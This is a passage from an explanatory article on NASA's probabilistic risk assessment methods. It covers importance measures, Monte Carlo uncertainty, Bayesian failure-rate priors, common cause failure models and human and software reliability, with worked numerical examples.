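| Controller fails | 0.1% | 1.0E-3 | 9.8 |
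| Both sensors fail from a shared cause | 0.1% | 1.0E-3 | 9.8 |
| Flight electronics fail although the valves isolated the leak | 0.1% | 9.1E-3 | 89 |
| One particular sensor fails independently | 0.001% | 1.03E-4 | 1.01 |

The controller contributes about 0.1% of the risk, so improving it would reduce the total by almost nothing. But if it were certain to fail, no leak would be isolated. One mission in a hundred would have a leak, one leak in ten would destroy the flight electronics, and the total would rise about tenfold, to 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0E-3. The controller's share is small only because it is so reliable. A manager who spent less on it because of its low share could be making a mistake, though not necessarily a large one, since a controller that failed a hundred times as often would raise the total by a little under a tenth.

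A single sensor has little importance by either measure, because the other sensor can do its job. A single valve has no backup, and its risk achievement worth is as high as the controller's.

The most interesting row may be the one for electronics that fail even though the valves have isolated the leak. Its probability is 1 in 100,000, which amounts to assuming that prompt isolation makes a leak harmless. If that were wrong, most leaks would destroy the spacecraft. The model's result therefore depends more on this assumption than on any piece of hardware, and a reviewer should ask what evidence supports it.

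Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts normally calculate risk achievement worth by solving the whole model again with the event set to certain. They warn in a footnote against just changing the probability in the table of cut sets. Setting the controller's failure probability to 1 there and adding up the rows again gives about 1.1E-3, but this sum still includes the row for the upstream leak. The cut sets are no longer minimal, because the location of the leak makes no difference when the controller is broken.

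They describe three further measures:

- **Risk reduction worth** is the total risk divided by the risk that would remain if the event could not happen. It is about 49 for upstream leaks if nothing else changes, and 1.001 for the controller. It gives the same ranking as Fussell-Vesely.
- The **Birnbaum measure** is the rate at which the total risk changes as the event's probability changes. It takes no account of how likely the event is, so very reliable parts can score highly.
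- The **differential importance measure**, which Borgonovo and Apostolakis introduced in 2001, is the share of a small change in the total risk that comes from each event.

The values of the differential measure can be added together, unlike Fussell-Vesely shares, which total about 300% in the hydrazine table because each cut set counts once for every event in it. In another of the guide's examples, an initiating event leads to mission failure only if two standby systems both fail. If every probability changes by the same percentage, the initiating event accounts for 29% of the change in risk, one standby system for 41% and the other for 29%, so a manager can compare whole systems. When the guide appeared in 2002, standard PRA software did not yet calculate the differential measure.

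### Solving large models

For models too large to solve by hand, NASA uses SAPHIRE, a program it adopted from the nuclear regulator around 2000. Analysts enter the event trees, fault trees and probabilities, and the software finds the minimal cut sets and calculates their total probability.

According to training slides from the NRC, most PRA software links fault trees to event trees, as in the hydrazine example. If the same component appears in several trees under the same name, the program treats it as one component and removes the duplication. If two analysts gave one controller different names, the program would treat it as two controllers that fail independently, which would affect the result. Software also can't detect connections that nobody has written into the logic, so analysts have to account for them by adding special events or writing rules that correct the list of cut sets afterwards.

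SAPHIRE also calculates a range for the result. Each input probability is uncertain, so the analysts enter it as a spread of possible values. The program draws a value at random for every input, calculates the total, and repeats this several thousand times. For the hydrazine leak, Stamatelatos and colleagues report a mean of 1.04E-4 and a median of 4.66E-5 from this sampling. Ninety per cent of the results lie between 5.73E-6 and 3.74E-4, so the top of the range is about 65 times the bottom.

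The mean differs by about 2% from the 1.02E-4 in the table of cut sets. Most of the difference is probably chance variation in the sampling. Stamatelatos and colleagues attribute it to the identical sensors and identical valves, since if one sensor is worse than expected, the other probably is too. Ignoring this effect can make an estimate too low, but here it can raise only the cut set in which both sensors fail independently. That cut set contributes 1.0E-9, and the difference is about 2,000 times larger. The difference has no practical importance, because the uncertainty in the inputs is far greater.

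## How likely is each failure, when so few spacecraft have flown?

The probabilities in the hydrazine example were illustrative. In a real assessment, analysts need a probability for every basic failure in the cut sets, but a new spacecraft has too few flights and failures to provide these. They therefore estimate each probability using data from other equipment, give it a range that reflects how well those data apply to the spacecraft, and revise it as tests and flights add evidence.

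### Sources of data

Stamatelatos and colleagues rank a record of identical components doing the same job under the same conditions as the best evidence about a component. Next come data on identical components under other conditions, such as on a test stand, then data on similar components from another program or a handbook, and finally general engineering knowledge and expert experience. Most assessments combine several of these sources. For the International Space Station, analysts used NASA data sets, reliability reports from contractors and from Russia, and handbooks of failure rates.

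To calculate a failure rate, an analyst needs both the number of failures and the total operating time. NASA's problem reports and anomaly records typically describe the failures but not the operating time. Ten valve failures in a million hours of combined operation give a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, while the same ten failures in 10,000 hours give a rate of 1 in 1,000 per hour.

The analyst also has to use the rate for the kind of failure in the scenario. In an example from Siriwardana, filters fail at an overall rate of 1.0E-5, but 80% of the failures are failures to filter and only 4% are ruptures. A scenario that involves a rupture should therefore use 4% of the overall rate, or 4.0E-7.

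If no record fits, analysts can predict the failure rate of an electronic part with MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook. They start from a base rate for the type of part and multiply it by factors for its surroundings, quality and electrical stress. For a common transistor, Stamatelatos and colleagues start from 0.0012 failures per million hours. They multiply this by 5.8 for equipment at a fixed site on the ground, 1.5 for the way the circuit uses the transistor, 1.2 for quality and 0.88 for voltage, and get 0.011 failures per million hours. Analysts then add up the rates of all the parts to estimate the rate for a whole unit.

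For structures, analysts can use a physics model. They treat the load on a part and the part's strength as uncertain quantities and calculate the chance that the load exceeds the strength. This converts a safety factor into a probability of failure, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. With the typical values in Siriwardana's slides, a part that just meets a safety factor of 1.4 has a failure probability of about 1 in 22 million. These values put the design load three standard deviations above the typical load. If the typical load equaled the design load, the same formulas would give about 1 in 135.

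### Error factors

Analysts express their trust in a source as an **error factor**, which sets the width of the range around an estimate. The 2025 training slides from Siriwardana include this chart:

| Source of the estimate | Same component | Similar component |
|---|---|---|
| Other launch vehicles | 3 | 4 |
| Other aerospace systems | 5 | 6 |
| Other industries | 6 | 7 |
| Prediction with MIL-HDBK-217F | 8 | 9 |

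An estimate based on the engineering judgement of people who are not experts on the component gets an error factor of 10 if they documented how they reached it and 15 if they did not. Analysts raise the factor further if they had to adjust the data for a different environment. The chart is titled a heuristic, so these factors are rules of thumb, not measured error rates.

The error factor usually describes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure rate follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm, then

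error factor = 95th percentile / median = median / 5th percentile = e^(1.645σ)

Suppose the median estimate is 1 in 10,000. With an error factor of 3, the analyst is 90% confident that the true value lies between 1 in 30,000 and about 1 in 3,300. With an error factor of 15, the range runs from 1 in 150,000 to about 1 in 670.

The distribution has a long tail towards high failure rates, which pulls the mean above the median. The mean is 1.25 times the median for an error factor of 3 and 3.9 times for an error factor of 15. An analyst who finds a single figure in a handbook therefore has to decide whether to treat it as the median or the mean. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat it as the median. The analysts for the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, enter a mean and an error factor into their software. If one analyst treated a weakly supported figure as a median and another as a mean,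 their mean failure rates could differ by a factor of nearly four.

### Failure on demand and failure over time

Components that must act when called on, such as a valve that has to close, need a different model from those that must keep working, such as a pump.

For failure on demand, analysts use the **binomial distribution**. If each demand has the same failure probability q, the probability of exactly k failures in n demands is

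Pr(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A valve that fails once in 1,000 demands on average has a 37% chance of working 1,000 times in a row. Passing all of 1,000 tests therefore doesn't show that a valve's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

For a component that has to keep running, the usual model is the **exponential distribution**. If the failure rate is λ, the probability of failure before time t is

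F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The related **Poisson distribution** gives the probability of k events in time t, and analysts use it for initiating events such as leaks:

Pr(k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)ᵏ / k!

If such an event happens once every 100 hours on average, a given 100 hours has a 37% chance of no events, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 92% chance of at most two.

The exponential and Poisson models assume a constant failure rate. The failure rate of real components often follows a "bathtub curve" instead. It is high at first, while engineers are still discovering design errors, then stays low for a while, and rises again as parts wear out. Engineers can model a changing rate with the Weibull distribution, but they need more data to fit it. The assumption of a constant rate is weakest for new spacecraft, which may fly only during the early period when the rate is high.

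### Updating an estimate when nothing has failed

The simplest estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the operating time. If nothing has failed, this gives zero, which is not credible after a short test. Bayesian statistics avoids the problem by combining the test result with what the analysts knew beforehand. In *Bayesian Statistics*, an introduction for reliability engineers, Botts (2025) attributes the difference between the classical and Bayesian schools mainly to how they define probability. Classical statistics allows only long-run frequencies, while the Bayesian school, like Kaplan, also accepts degrees of belief, so an analyst can assign probabilities to possible values of a failure rate.

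The analyst starts with a **prior**, a distribution that describes her beliefs before the test. For each possible failure rate, she works out the **likelihood**, which is the probability of the observed result if that rate were the true one. Bayes' theorem then gives the **posterior**, her updated belief:

Pr(λ | E) = Pr(E | λ) × Pr(λ) / Pr(E)

where E is the evidence. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a case in which only two failure rates are possible, 0.001 and 0.01 per hour. The analyst gives the lower rate a probability of 0.6 and the higher one 0.4. She then tests five components for 100 hours each, and none fails. The probability of 500 component-hours without a failure is e^(−500λ).

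| Failure rate per hour | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.607 | 0.364 | 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.0067 | 0.0027 | 0.007 |

Each posterior is the product in the fourth column divided by the sum of that column. If the true rate were 0.01, the components would almost certainly have had at least one failure, so the lack of failures makes that rate very unlikely. The average failure rate falls from 0.0046 to about 0.0011 per hour.

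The strong result depends partly on the analyst's choice to consider only two rates. If the true rate were 0.0001 per hour, she would give it a probability of zero after any amount of testing, because she started it at zero. Analysts normally avoid this problem by spreading the prior over a continuous range. Stamatelatos and colleagues repeat the calculation with a lognormal prior that has a median of 0.003 per hour and an error factor of 10. After the same 500 hours without a failure, the mean falls from 0.008 to 0.0013 per hour and the 95th percentile from 0.03 to 0.0037.

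They also try a gamma distribution, which makes the arithmetic much easier. A gamma prior has two parameters, α and β, and it works as if the analyst had already seen α failures in β hours. After k more failures in T more hours, the mean is simply

(α + k) / (β + T)

The gamma prior with the same mean and standard deviation as the lognormal one has α = 0.16 and β = 20. After 500 hours without a failure, its mean is 0.16/520, or about 0.0003 per hour. The lognormal prior gave a figure about four times as high from the same test. The difference comes only from the priors' shapes. The gamma prior puts much more weight on rates close to zero. An analyst may choose it for convenience without noticing that it also makes the component look safer.

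### One flight, one success

The prior matters even more for a new rocket, because each flight provides only one result. For a failure probability per flight, the convenient prior is the beta distribution, which also has parameters α and β. After k failures in N flights, the mean failure probability is

(k + α) / (N + α + β)

An analyst who wants to assume as little as possible can use the **Jeffreys prior**, which sets α and β to 0.5. It counts as half a failure and half a success before the first flight. If the rocket then flies once and succeeds, the mean failure probability is

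(0 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25

This calculation leaves out what engineers have learned from analysing and testing the rocket's parts, and from how other rockets have performed. It would be absurd to tell a crew, based on the calculation alone, that their rocket has a 1 in 4 chance of failing.

One way to estimate a new rocket's chance of failure is to start from the history of other new rockets. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) counted failures in the first two flights of new or heavily modified US launch vehicles built by experienced developers, and found 15 in 151 launches, or about 1 in 10. They then split the failures by type of equipment and applied the results to a hypothetical rocket with two stages, five liquid-fuelled engines and two solid motors. Its estimated failure probability on the first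 flight is higher, at 0.134, because it has more engines than the average rocket. The estimate falls to 0.070 after one success and to 0.013 after ten.

After a single success, the estimated probability of failure is therefore 0.25 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.070 with the other. More successes would not settle the disagreement. After ten in a row, the Jeffreys estimate would be 0.045, still more than three times the other one. Each success lowers both estimates by nearly the same proportion because each prior counts for about as much as one flight. The estimates would move closer together in relative terms only if the rocket failed.

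Analysts also use judgement when they apply historical data. Cross and Vesely let them give equipment credit for earlier experience, for example by treating a proven upper-stage engine as if it had already completed five flights on the new rocket. In their example, such credits reduce the first-flight failure estimate from 0.134 to about 0.09. A safety regulator may prefer a much higher starting estimate. In October 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed assuming a failure probability of 0.31 for each of a new rocket's first 15 flights, although it later called that method "rigid" and replaced it. These figures support an older memorandum from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which calls the choice of prior the critical point of any Bayesian analysis.

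### How wrong priors behaved on the Space Station

The Space Station has run long enough to show how accurate some priors were. Owens, Piontek and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Needed for Failure Rate Estimation, Validation, and Uncertainty Reduction*, studied its replaceable units, the boxes of equipment that a crew can swap out. Among units with updated estimates, about 85% had started with a failure rate that was too high and 15% with one that was too low. Most of the errors were therefore on the cautious side, but 12% of units in the life-support systems now have an estimated failure rate more than twice the original figure. These comparisons may understate the errors, because the updated estimates still partly depend on the original priors.

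Owens and colleagues simulated ten years of continuous testing to see how quickly data correct a bad prior. The unit they simulated fails once every two and a half years on average, and it failed four times in the simulation. They gave each prior an error factor of 4, a common value for space systems. A prior failure rate that was five times too high led to a final estimate 18% too high, while one that was five times too low led to a final estimate 44% too low. The low estimate was the most misleading of the three tested with this error factor, but it also had the narrowest range, so an analyst would have had the most confidence in it.

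The difference comes from the gamma formula. With an error factor of 4, the low prior is equivalent to about one failure in 106,000 hours, which is more experience than the whole ten-year test of 87,600 hours. The high prior is equivalent to about one failure in 4,200 hours, so the test soon outweighs it. Using the same error factor for every component therefore gives optimistic guesses more weight than pessimistic ones. Owens and colleagues tried other ways of setting the spread, and some corrected low guesses faster but high ones more slowly. With a Jeffreys prior, which ignores the original guess, the final estimate was about 13% too high.

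Ignoring the initial guess about a failure rate can also mean carrying more spare parts. For a hypothetical 1,100-day Mars mission, planners using the Jeffreys prior, which leaves out that guess, would need about 6,200 kg of spares for the life-support systems, compared with 4,400 to 4,700 kg under the other methods. Owens and colleagues recommend testing several copies of a unit at once, since ten copies running for one year produce ten years of operating data.

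### Chance and lack of knowledge

Analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. **Aleatory uncertainty** is chance variation, such as in when a pump fails. **Epistemic uncertainty** is lack of knowledge about the true probabilities or the right model, such as not knowing the pump's failure rate. More testing can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

The example with two possible failure rates contains both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. At a rate of 0.001 per hour, a component has a 90% chance of surviving 100 hours. At 0.01 per hour, the chance is 37%. Before the test, the analyst did not know which rate the components had, so her figure of 69% was an average over the two possibilities. The test removed nearly all of this epistemic uncertainty and raised the average to 90%. The remaining 10% chance of failure is aleatory, and only a better component or a shorter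 mission would reduce it.

The distinction helps a manager decide whether to pay for more tests or a redesign. If most of the uncertainty is epistemic, a test may show that an expensive redesign is unnecessary. Further tests will only confirm the failure rate if it is already well known and too high.

Stamatelatos and colleagues regard both aleatory and epistemic probabilities as degrees of belief and separate them only to communicate more clearly. Some other specialists treat aleatory probabilities as real frequencies and only epistemic ones as beliefs, but the arithmetic is the same under both views.

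### From uncertain inputs to a range for the result

SAPHIRE uses **Monte Carlo sampling** to carry the uncertainty in the inputs through to the final result. It repeatedly draws random values for the inputs and calculates the total risk each time. The average of these totals is the mean risk, and the analyst can sort them to find the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

Purely random draws may include too few values from the tails of the distributions. **Latin hypercube sampling** reduces this problem by dividing each distribution into intervals of equal probability and drawing one value from each interval. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest starting with at least 5,000 draws and adding 1,000 or more at a time until the mean, standard deviation and percentiles change by less than 1.5% on average.

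The computer has to use the same draw for identical components, such as the two hydrazine sensors. This had a negligible effect on the total for the hydrazine leak, but for a pair of components whose failure probability has an error factor of 10, separate draws would make the mean probability of both failing about seven times too low. In NASA's software, analysts prevent this by putting such components in the same "correlation class". Siriwardana notes that components can share a class only if their operating times are also identical.

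For the hydrazine leak, the mean of 1.04E-4 is more than twice the median, and about three-quarters of the sampled values are below the mean. A reader who sees only "about 1 in 10,000" may think this is the most likely value, or that the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower.

Two designs can also have the same mean failure probability but very different uncertainty. Suppose both have a mean of 1 in 10,000, but one has an error factor of 3 and the other 15. The first design's 90% range runs from about 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 4,200, and the second's from about 1 in 580,000 to 1 in 2,600. With an error factor of 15, half of the mean comes from the highest 5% of possible values, where analysts usually have the least evidence. A few tests might show that the second design is much safer than the first, or much more dangerous.

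The mean is still the right choice when somebody needs a single probability for the next flight, because it averages over everything the analysts consider possible, but it should be reported with the range.

The range covers only part of the uncertainty. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that it depends on the assumption that the model's structure and the analysts' input distributions are correct. If the analysts had left out the leak upstream of the valves, the computer would still have produced a range, but around a total that was far too low. Analysts check such assumptions separately, by changing one and solving the model again.

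### Are expert priors only guesses?

The most common objection to basing a prior on expert opinion is that the prior is still a guess, even if the results are calculated to three digits. When experts in a major study of nuclear plants estimated how likely different physical models were to be true, critics complained that voting was replacing experiments and hard science.

Psychological research partly supports the critics. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that people estimate medians fairly well but tend to place the mean too close to the median. For rare events, they report, even the median may be far off. Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The guide advises against asking them for a failure rate directly, because nobody can observe one. It also suggests treating an expert's lower and upper bounds as the 20th and 80th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th.

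That correction can be drastic. If an expert puts a failure rate between 1.0E-5 and 1.0E-3, the correction raises the error factor from 10 to about 90 and the mean to 4.2E-3, which is above the highest value the expert thought plausible.

Aven (2010) makes the deeper criticism that a probability does not show how much knowledge lies behind it. He asks the reader to imagine a risk analyst in the 1970s who estimated a 1% chance that a diver in the offshore oil industry would develop health problems over the next 30 years. Nothing known at the time strongly suggested otherwise, yet many divers later became seriously ill. He also cites a Norwegian gas plant where the estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths rose by a factor of 56 between an assessment made before the engineering work began and one made once the details were known. Aven wants analysts to describe their background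 knowledge and assumptions as part of the risk, alongside the probability.

Stamatelatos and colleagues reply that many decisions cannot wait for the experiments, and that a formal assessment may lead managers to wait for them. An engineer who refuses to state a prior still has to decide whether a valve is good enough, and colleagues cannot check a judgement that she keeps to herself. A written prior shows where the figure came from and how sure the analyst was. Others can replace it, and Bayes' theorem specifies how much each new result should change it. With enough data, analysts who started from different priors will reach similar estimates, provided that none of the priors ruled out the true value.

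This is a good argument for stating priors, but a weaker one for the numbers themselves. NASA seldom gets enough data to outweigh the prior, and the simulated ten-year test shows how long a bad prior can distort the estimate. Putting a wide range around the prior may not help either. Before Challenger, experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000. Even with the largest error factor on today's chart, the top of the range around that figure would have been only about 1 in 6,700, and a booster failed on the 25th flight.

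## How are failures with a shared cause, human error and software counted?

To estimate how often two components will fail together, an analyst needs to know how often a single cause disables both, as well as how often each one fails. Suppose a spacecraft has two identical valves, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are unrelated, both valves will fail in the same use once in a million uses. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from something that disables both, such as contaminated propellant, they will fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often.

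NASA calls the failure of two or more similar components from one shared cause a **common cause failure**. Human error and software faults can both cause such failures. A technician may make the same mistake on every valve, and identical computers running the same program share its errors. Analysts have much less data on human error and software faults than on valve failures, so they use separate methods to assess human error and software.

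### Why backups fail together

Stamatelatos and colleagues list real failures with a shared cause. On the ninth Shuttle flight, hydrazine leaks led to explosions in two of the auxiliary power units. In Challenger's booster, two O-rings failed in the same joint. At a nuclear plant, a worker who wanted to paint the ceiling put his ladder near two redundant pumps and accidentally tripped both. A maintenance contractor who did not know how a set of redundant valves was assembled got lubricant into their motor windings and disabled several of the valves.

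Each shared-cause failure needs a root cause, such as excessive heat, and a coupling factor that exposes several components to it, such as a shared location or design. Designers usually build in redundancy with identical units, which also creates coupling factors. Analysts therefore look for groups of components with the same design, location, procedures or maintenance crew.

The common cause event covers only the shared causes that analysts have not modelled separately. If two pumps depend on one power supply, for example, analysts include the supply by name in the fault tree rather than counting its failure as a common cause failure.

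Analysts have to add this event before they solve the model, because PRA software often discards cut sets with very low probabilities to save computing time. If three failures are modeled as independent, their joint probability may be so small that the program drops the combination, and the analyst would then never see that the components share a cause.

### The beta factor

The oldest common cause model, which Fleming introduced in 1975, uses one extra number. The **beta factor**, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from shared causes. If each of two components has a total failure probability of q, then

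Pr(both fail) = [(1 − β)q]² + βq

The first term covers two independent failures and the second covers one shared failure. For the two valves, q is 0.001 and β is 0.1, which gives 0.0009² + 0.0001, or about 1.01E-4. The shared term makes up more than 99% of the total. Halving each valve's failure probability would therefore only halve the probability of losing both, rather than cut it to a quarter as it would if all failures were independent.

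Stamatelatos and colleagues give an average β of 0.1 across many kinds of equipment, with values for particular components differing from it by a factor of about two. The two pressure sensors in the hydrazine example also fit a β of 0.1. An analysis of 474 in-flight anomaly reports from the Shuttle orbiters gave a β of 0.13.

The beta factor model works less well for larger groups because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit. But a bad batch of parts might disable only two units out of three.

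### The alpha factor

The **alpha factor** model allows for partial failures of a group. Take three identical components in a system that fails when any two of them fail. NASA's formula is

Pr(system fails) ≈ 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃

- Q₁ is the probability that one particular component fails independently.
- Q₂ is the probability that a shared cause disables one particular pair and leaves the third component working.
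- Q₃ is the probability that a shared cause disables all three.

The first two terms have a factor of 3 because three components form three different pairs.

The alpha factors come from records of past failures. αₖ is the fraction of failure events that disabled exactly k components. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, a record of 89 events contains 85 single failures, 3 double failures and 1 triple failure, so α₁ is 0.955, α₂ is 0.034 and α₃ is 0.011. For a group of m components, each with a total failure probability of Qₜ, one standard conversion is

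Qₖ = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ / αₜ) × Qₜ

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 failed components from the remaining m − 1, and αₜ is α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ for a group of three.

If Qₜ is 0.001, Q₁ is 9.0E-4, and Q₂ and Q₃ are both 3.2E-5. The system's failure probability is about 1.3E-4. If failures were independent, it would be 3.0E-6. Four of the 89 recorded events raise the estimate by a factor of more than 40, and misclassifying a single event could change it noticeably.

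Siriwardana's 2025 training slides give 3Q₁³ + Q₃ as the failure probability of a system that fails only when all three components fail. The first term should be Q₁³, since three components can all fail independently in only one way. The mistake comes from the general formula on the next slide, which multiplies the independent term by the number of components instead of the number of combinations that cause failure. Both numbers are 3 for a system that fails when any two of its three components fail. The error hardly matters here, because Q₁³ is less than one in a billion and Q₃ is tens of thousands of times larger. According to the slides, analysts also model the independent failures separately, with gates in the fault tree.

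### How much redundancy helps

Harden (2017), in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy*, calculated the benefit of adding communication lines between a spacecraft's computer and a remote terminal. Each line has an illustrative failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and one working line is enough. The last column shows the result if there were no common cause failures.

| Number of lines | Alpha factor for losing all lines | Chance of losing all lines | Chance if failures were independent |
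|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.0688 | 1 in 14,300 | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 0.0412 | 1 in 24,300 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 4 | 0.0252 | 1 in 39,700 | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 8 | 0.0043 | 1 in 233,200 | 1 in 10²⁴ |

The second line removes 93% of the risk. The next six together remove most of the rest, but this lowers the failure probability by less than 7 in 100,000, and each one adds weight and cost. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) likewise concludes that identical units beyond the first two or three usually add little.

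Common cause failure is a problem for design rules that require a fixed number of backups. In *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*, Anderson, Stott and colleagues include it, along with added system complexity, among the limits on such rules for crewed rockets. Jones suggests using different technologies and manufacturers, separating and shielding the units, and avoiding shared power or controls. Spare parts have the same weakness as identical backups. In an earlier paper, from 2016, Jones found that the history of the Space Station's life-support systems pointed to common cause failures that would probably need design changes, which a crew on the way to Mars could not easily make.

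### Borrowing from nuclear plants

The alpha factors for the Space Launch System come from data on nuclear power plants. According to Siriwardana, the analysts use a 2020 update of estimates from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database because there is too little historical data on rockets. Hark, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, also say that Marshall uses the nuclear data because it lacks a more appropriate source, and that the true size of the common cause risk remains uncertain.

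A nuclear pump and a rocket valve may have very different failure rates, but alpha factors are only proportions, so they may transfer better. The Shuttle's β of 0.13 supports this, since it is close to the general average of 0.1. However, the Shuttle figure is an average over a whole orbiter and is a poor guide to a particular valve or sensor on a new rocket. Because the shared-cause term usually dominates the result, using half the true factor would also make the estimated risk of losing a redundant pair about half what it should be.

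The nuclear estimates have their own weaknesses. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a different paper by Stott, Britton and colleagues, points out that the estimates combine data from plants with different designs, hardware and maintenance. Analysts had to judge which failures shared a cause, partly from how close together in time they occurred. The database also does not record how often each component had to work, so analysts estimated this from plant records.

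Stott and colleagues found a more specific problem in how analysts convert the data. Some plants test all the units in a redundant group together, while others "stagger" the tests, checking one unit at a time. The nuclear guidance has a formula for each practice. For three units, the staggered formula counts three opportunities per testing cycle for all three to fail together, but Stott and colleagues argue that there is only one. Counting more opportunities lowers the probability calculated from the same number of failures. For the 89 events above, the staggered formula gives a system failure probability of 6.5E-5, about half the 1.3E-4 from the other formula.

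Under Constellation, NASA's earlier program to return to the Moon, analysts could not agree on a formula, so each part of the program chose its own. Stott and colleagues objected that one design could then look safer than another only because its analysts had assumed staggered testing. They recommend the non-staggered formula regardless of how NASA tests the hardware, and Siriwardana now generally recommends it for spacecraft.

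Some spacecraft also have larger groups of components than the nuclear data cover. *Modeling Common Cause Failures of Thrusters on ISS Visiting Vehicles* (Haught and Duncan, 2014) covers vehicles with as many as 32 thrusters, but its nuclear source gave factors only for groups of up to six.

On balance, borrowing power-plant data is reasonable for a first estimate, and much better than assuming that failures are independent, but the result should not decide a close choice between two designs. Hark and colleagues advise designers to consider a range of values. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a newer version of the model that includes the causes of failure. This version might help analysts adapt the data, since in principle they could give less weight to causes that are common at power plants but rare on rockets.

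### Human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at the tasks a mission depends on. Analysts sort the errors by when they happen, because this determines where they belong in the model:

- **Type A** errors happen before the initiating event, such as a technician calibrating a sensor wrongly. They usually go into fault trees.
- **Type B** errors cause the initiating event, such as an operator accidentally cutting the power. The data on how often the event happens usually include them already.
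- **Type C** errors happen in the response to the event, such as a crew failing to start a backup system. They can appear in event trees, fault trees or individual cut sets.

Analysts divide Type C errors into failures to diagnose the problem in time and failures to take the right action afterwards. Familiar tasks that people do almost automatically have the lowest error rates. Following written rules is slower and less reliable, and solving an unfamiliar problem is the least reliable.

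Analysts first run the model with deliberately high probabilities of human error, typically between 0.1 and 1. If an error still makes no important contribution to the risk, they don't analyze it further. They study the others in detail.

The best-known detailed method is the **Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP)**, which Swain and Guttmann described in a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator. An analyst divides a task into steps and looks up a basic error probability for each. For example, the handbook gives a median probability of 0.001 for skipping a step in a short written procedure and 0.003 for skipping one in a long procedure. The probability of misreading a display is 0.001 if it is digital and 0.003 if it is analogue.

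The analyst then multiplies each probability by **performance shaping factors**, which describe the person and the working conditions. A novice crew can double the error rate. Extreme stress can double it for step-by-step tasks and raise it fivefold for tasks that keep changing. The analyst also multiplies by the chance that nobody catches the error, which is typically 0.1 when a second person checks the work. The results for each step are then added together.

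Stamatelatos and colleagues apply the method to a fragile piece of optical equipment that workers pack, unpack and install. Each step has a basic error probability of 0.03. Several checks can catch mistakes in packing and unpacking, but only one inspector checks the installation. With a 0.1 chance that the inspector misses an error, installation contributes 0.03 × 0.1, or 0.003. The listed inputs give a total of about 0.0038, slightly more than the 0.0035 in the guide. A second independent inspector at installation would reduce the total to about 0.001.

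That improvement depends on the second inspector working independently. If he assumes his colleague did the job properly, he may miss the same mistake. THERP has five levels of dependence. If two people each have a 1% chance of error, the chance that both err ranges from 1 in 10,000 with no dependence to 1 in 100 with complete dependence. At the "high" level, it is about 1 in 200.

THERP's probabilities describe nuclear plant workers and rest heavily on expert judgement, with some data from simulators. Stamatelatos and colleagues urge caution in using them for spaceflight. They consider the figures for maintenance and for following known procedures more transferable than those for diagnosing an emergency, which depend more on the situation. Analysts seldom model management directly, although it affects training, procedures and the pressure people work under.

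### Ten seconds to destroy a rocket

The assessment for Cassini, a Saturn probe that carried plutonium, included an emergency for which the nuclear tables were no use. If the rocket's guidance failed after launch, a flight control officer on the ground had to recognise the problem and send a command to destroy the rocket. An automatic system would destroy it only if it started to break apart. The analysts needed the probability that the officer would not act in time.

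The analysts ignored errors in pushing the button, which was quick and simple, and concentrated on the decision. They had no data on response times, so they relied on expert judgement. A visible sign of trouble, such as the rocket tilting past a certain angle, might take up to six seconds to appear. The officer would then have to confirm it and decide, perhaps reluctantly, to destroy the rocket as a last resort. The analysts combined the two delays and assumed that the command would come after 2 to 15 seconds, with every moment in that range equally likely.

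For a time limit of t seconds between 2 and 15, the probability of failing to act is then

Pr(no command by t) = (15 − t) / 13

With 10 seconds available, this gives 0.38. Each second more or less changes the result by about 0.08.

Stamatelatos and colleagues compare this estimate with the Human Cognitive Reliability model, which estimates failure from the available time and the person's median response time. With a median of 8.5 seconds, the model gives failure probabilities of 0.30 for an almost automatic response, 0.38 for following rules and 0.41 for solving an unfamiliar problem. They say the last two agree well with the first estimate. But the 8.5 seconds comes from the same expert judgement, so the comparison tests the shape of the curve, not whether the officer would take that long.

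The result is very sensitive to this figure. With a median of 3.5 seconds, the rule-following version gives a failure probability of only 0.038. The guide takes the 3.5 seconds from the Cassini assessment's "best estimate" of the officer's own response time, which it describes as spread evenly between 2 and 8 seconds. The median of that range is 5 seconds, which would give a failure probability of about 0.12. Timing officers in realistic simulations would probably improve the estimate more than choosing a better formula.

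### Why software needs a different model

Software does not wear out. A programming error is there from the start but has no effect until the program meets conditions that trigger it. Flight time matters only because a longer flight gives those conditions more chance to occur. A constant failure rate per hour, which can work well for a pump, therefore describes software poorly.

Backup computers may not protect against a software error, because computers running the same program on the same inputs will all make the same error. Engineers can give them different programs instead. NASA (2022), in training material on common cause failures in software, treats this dissimilar software as additional protection on top of a robust development process.

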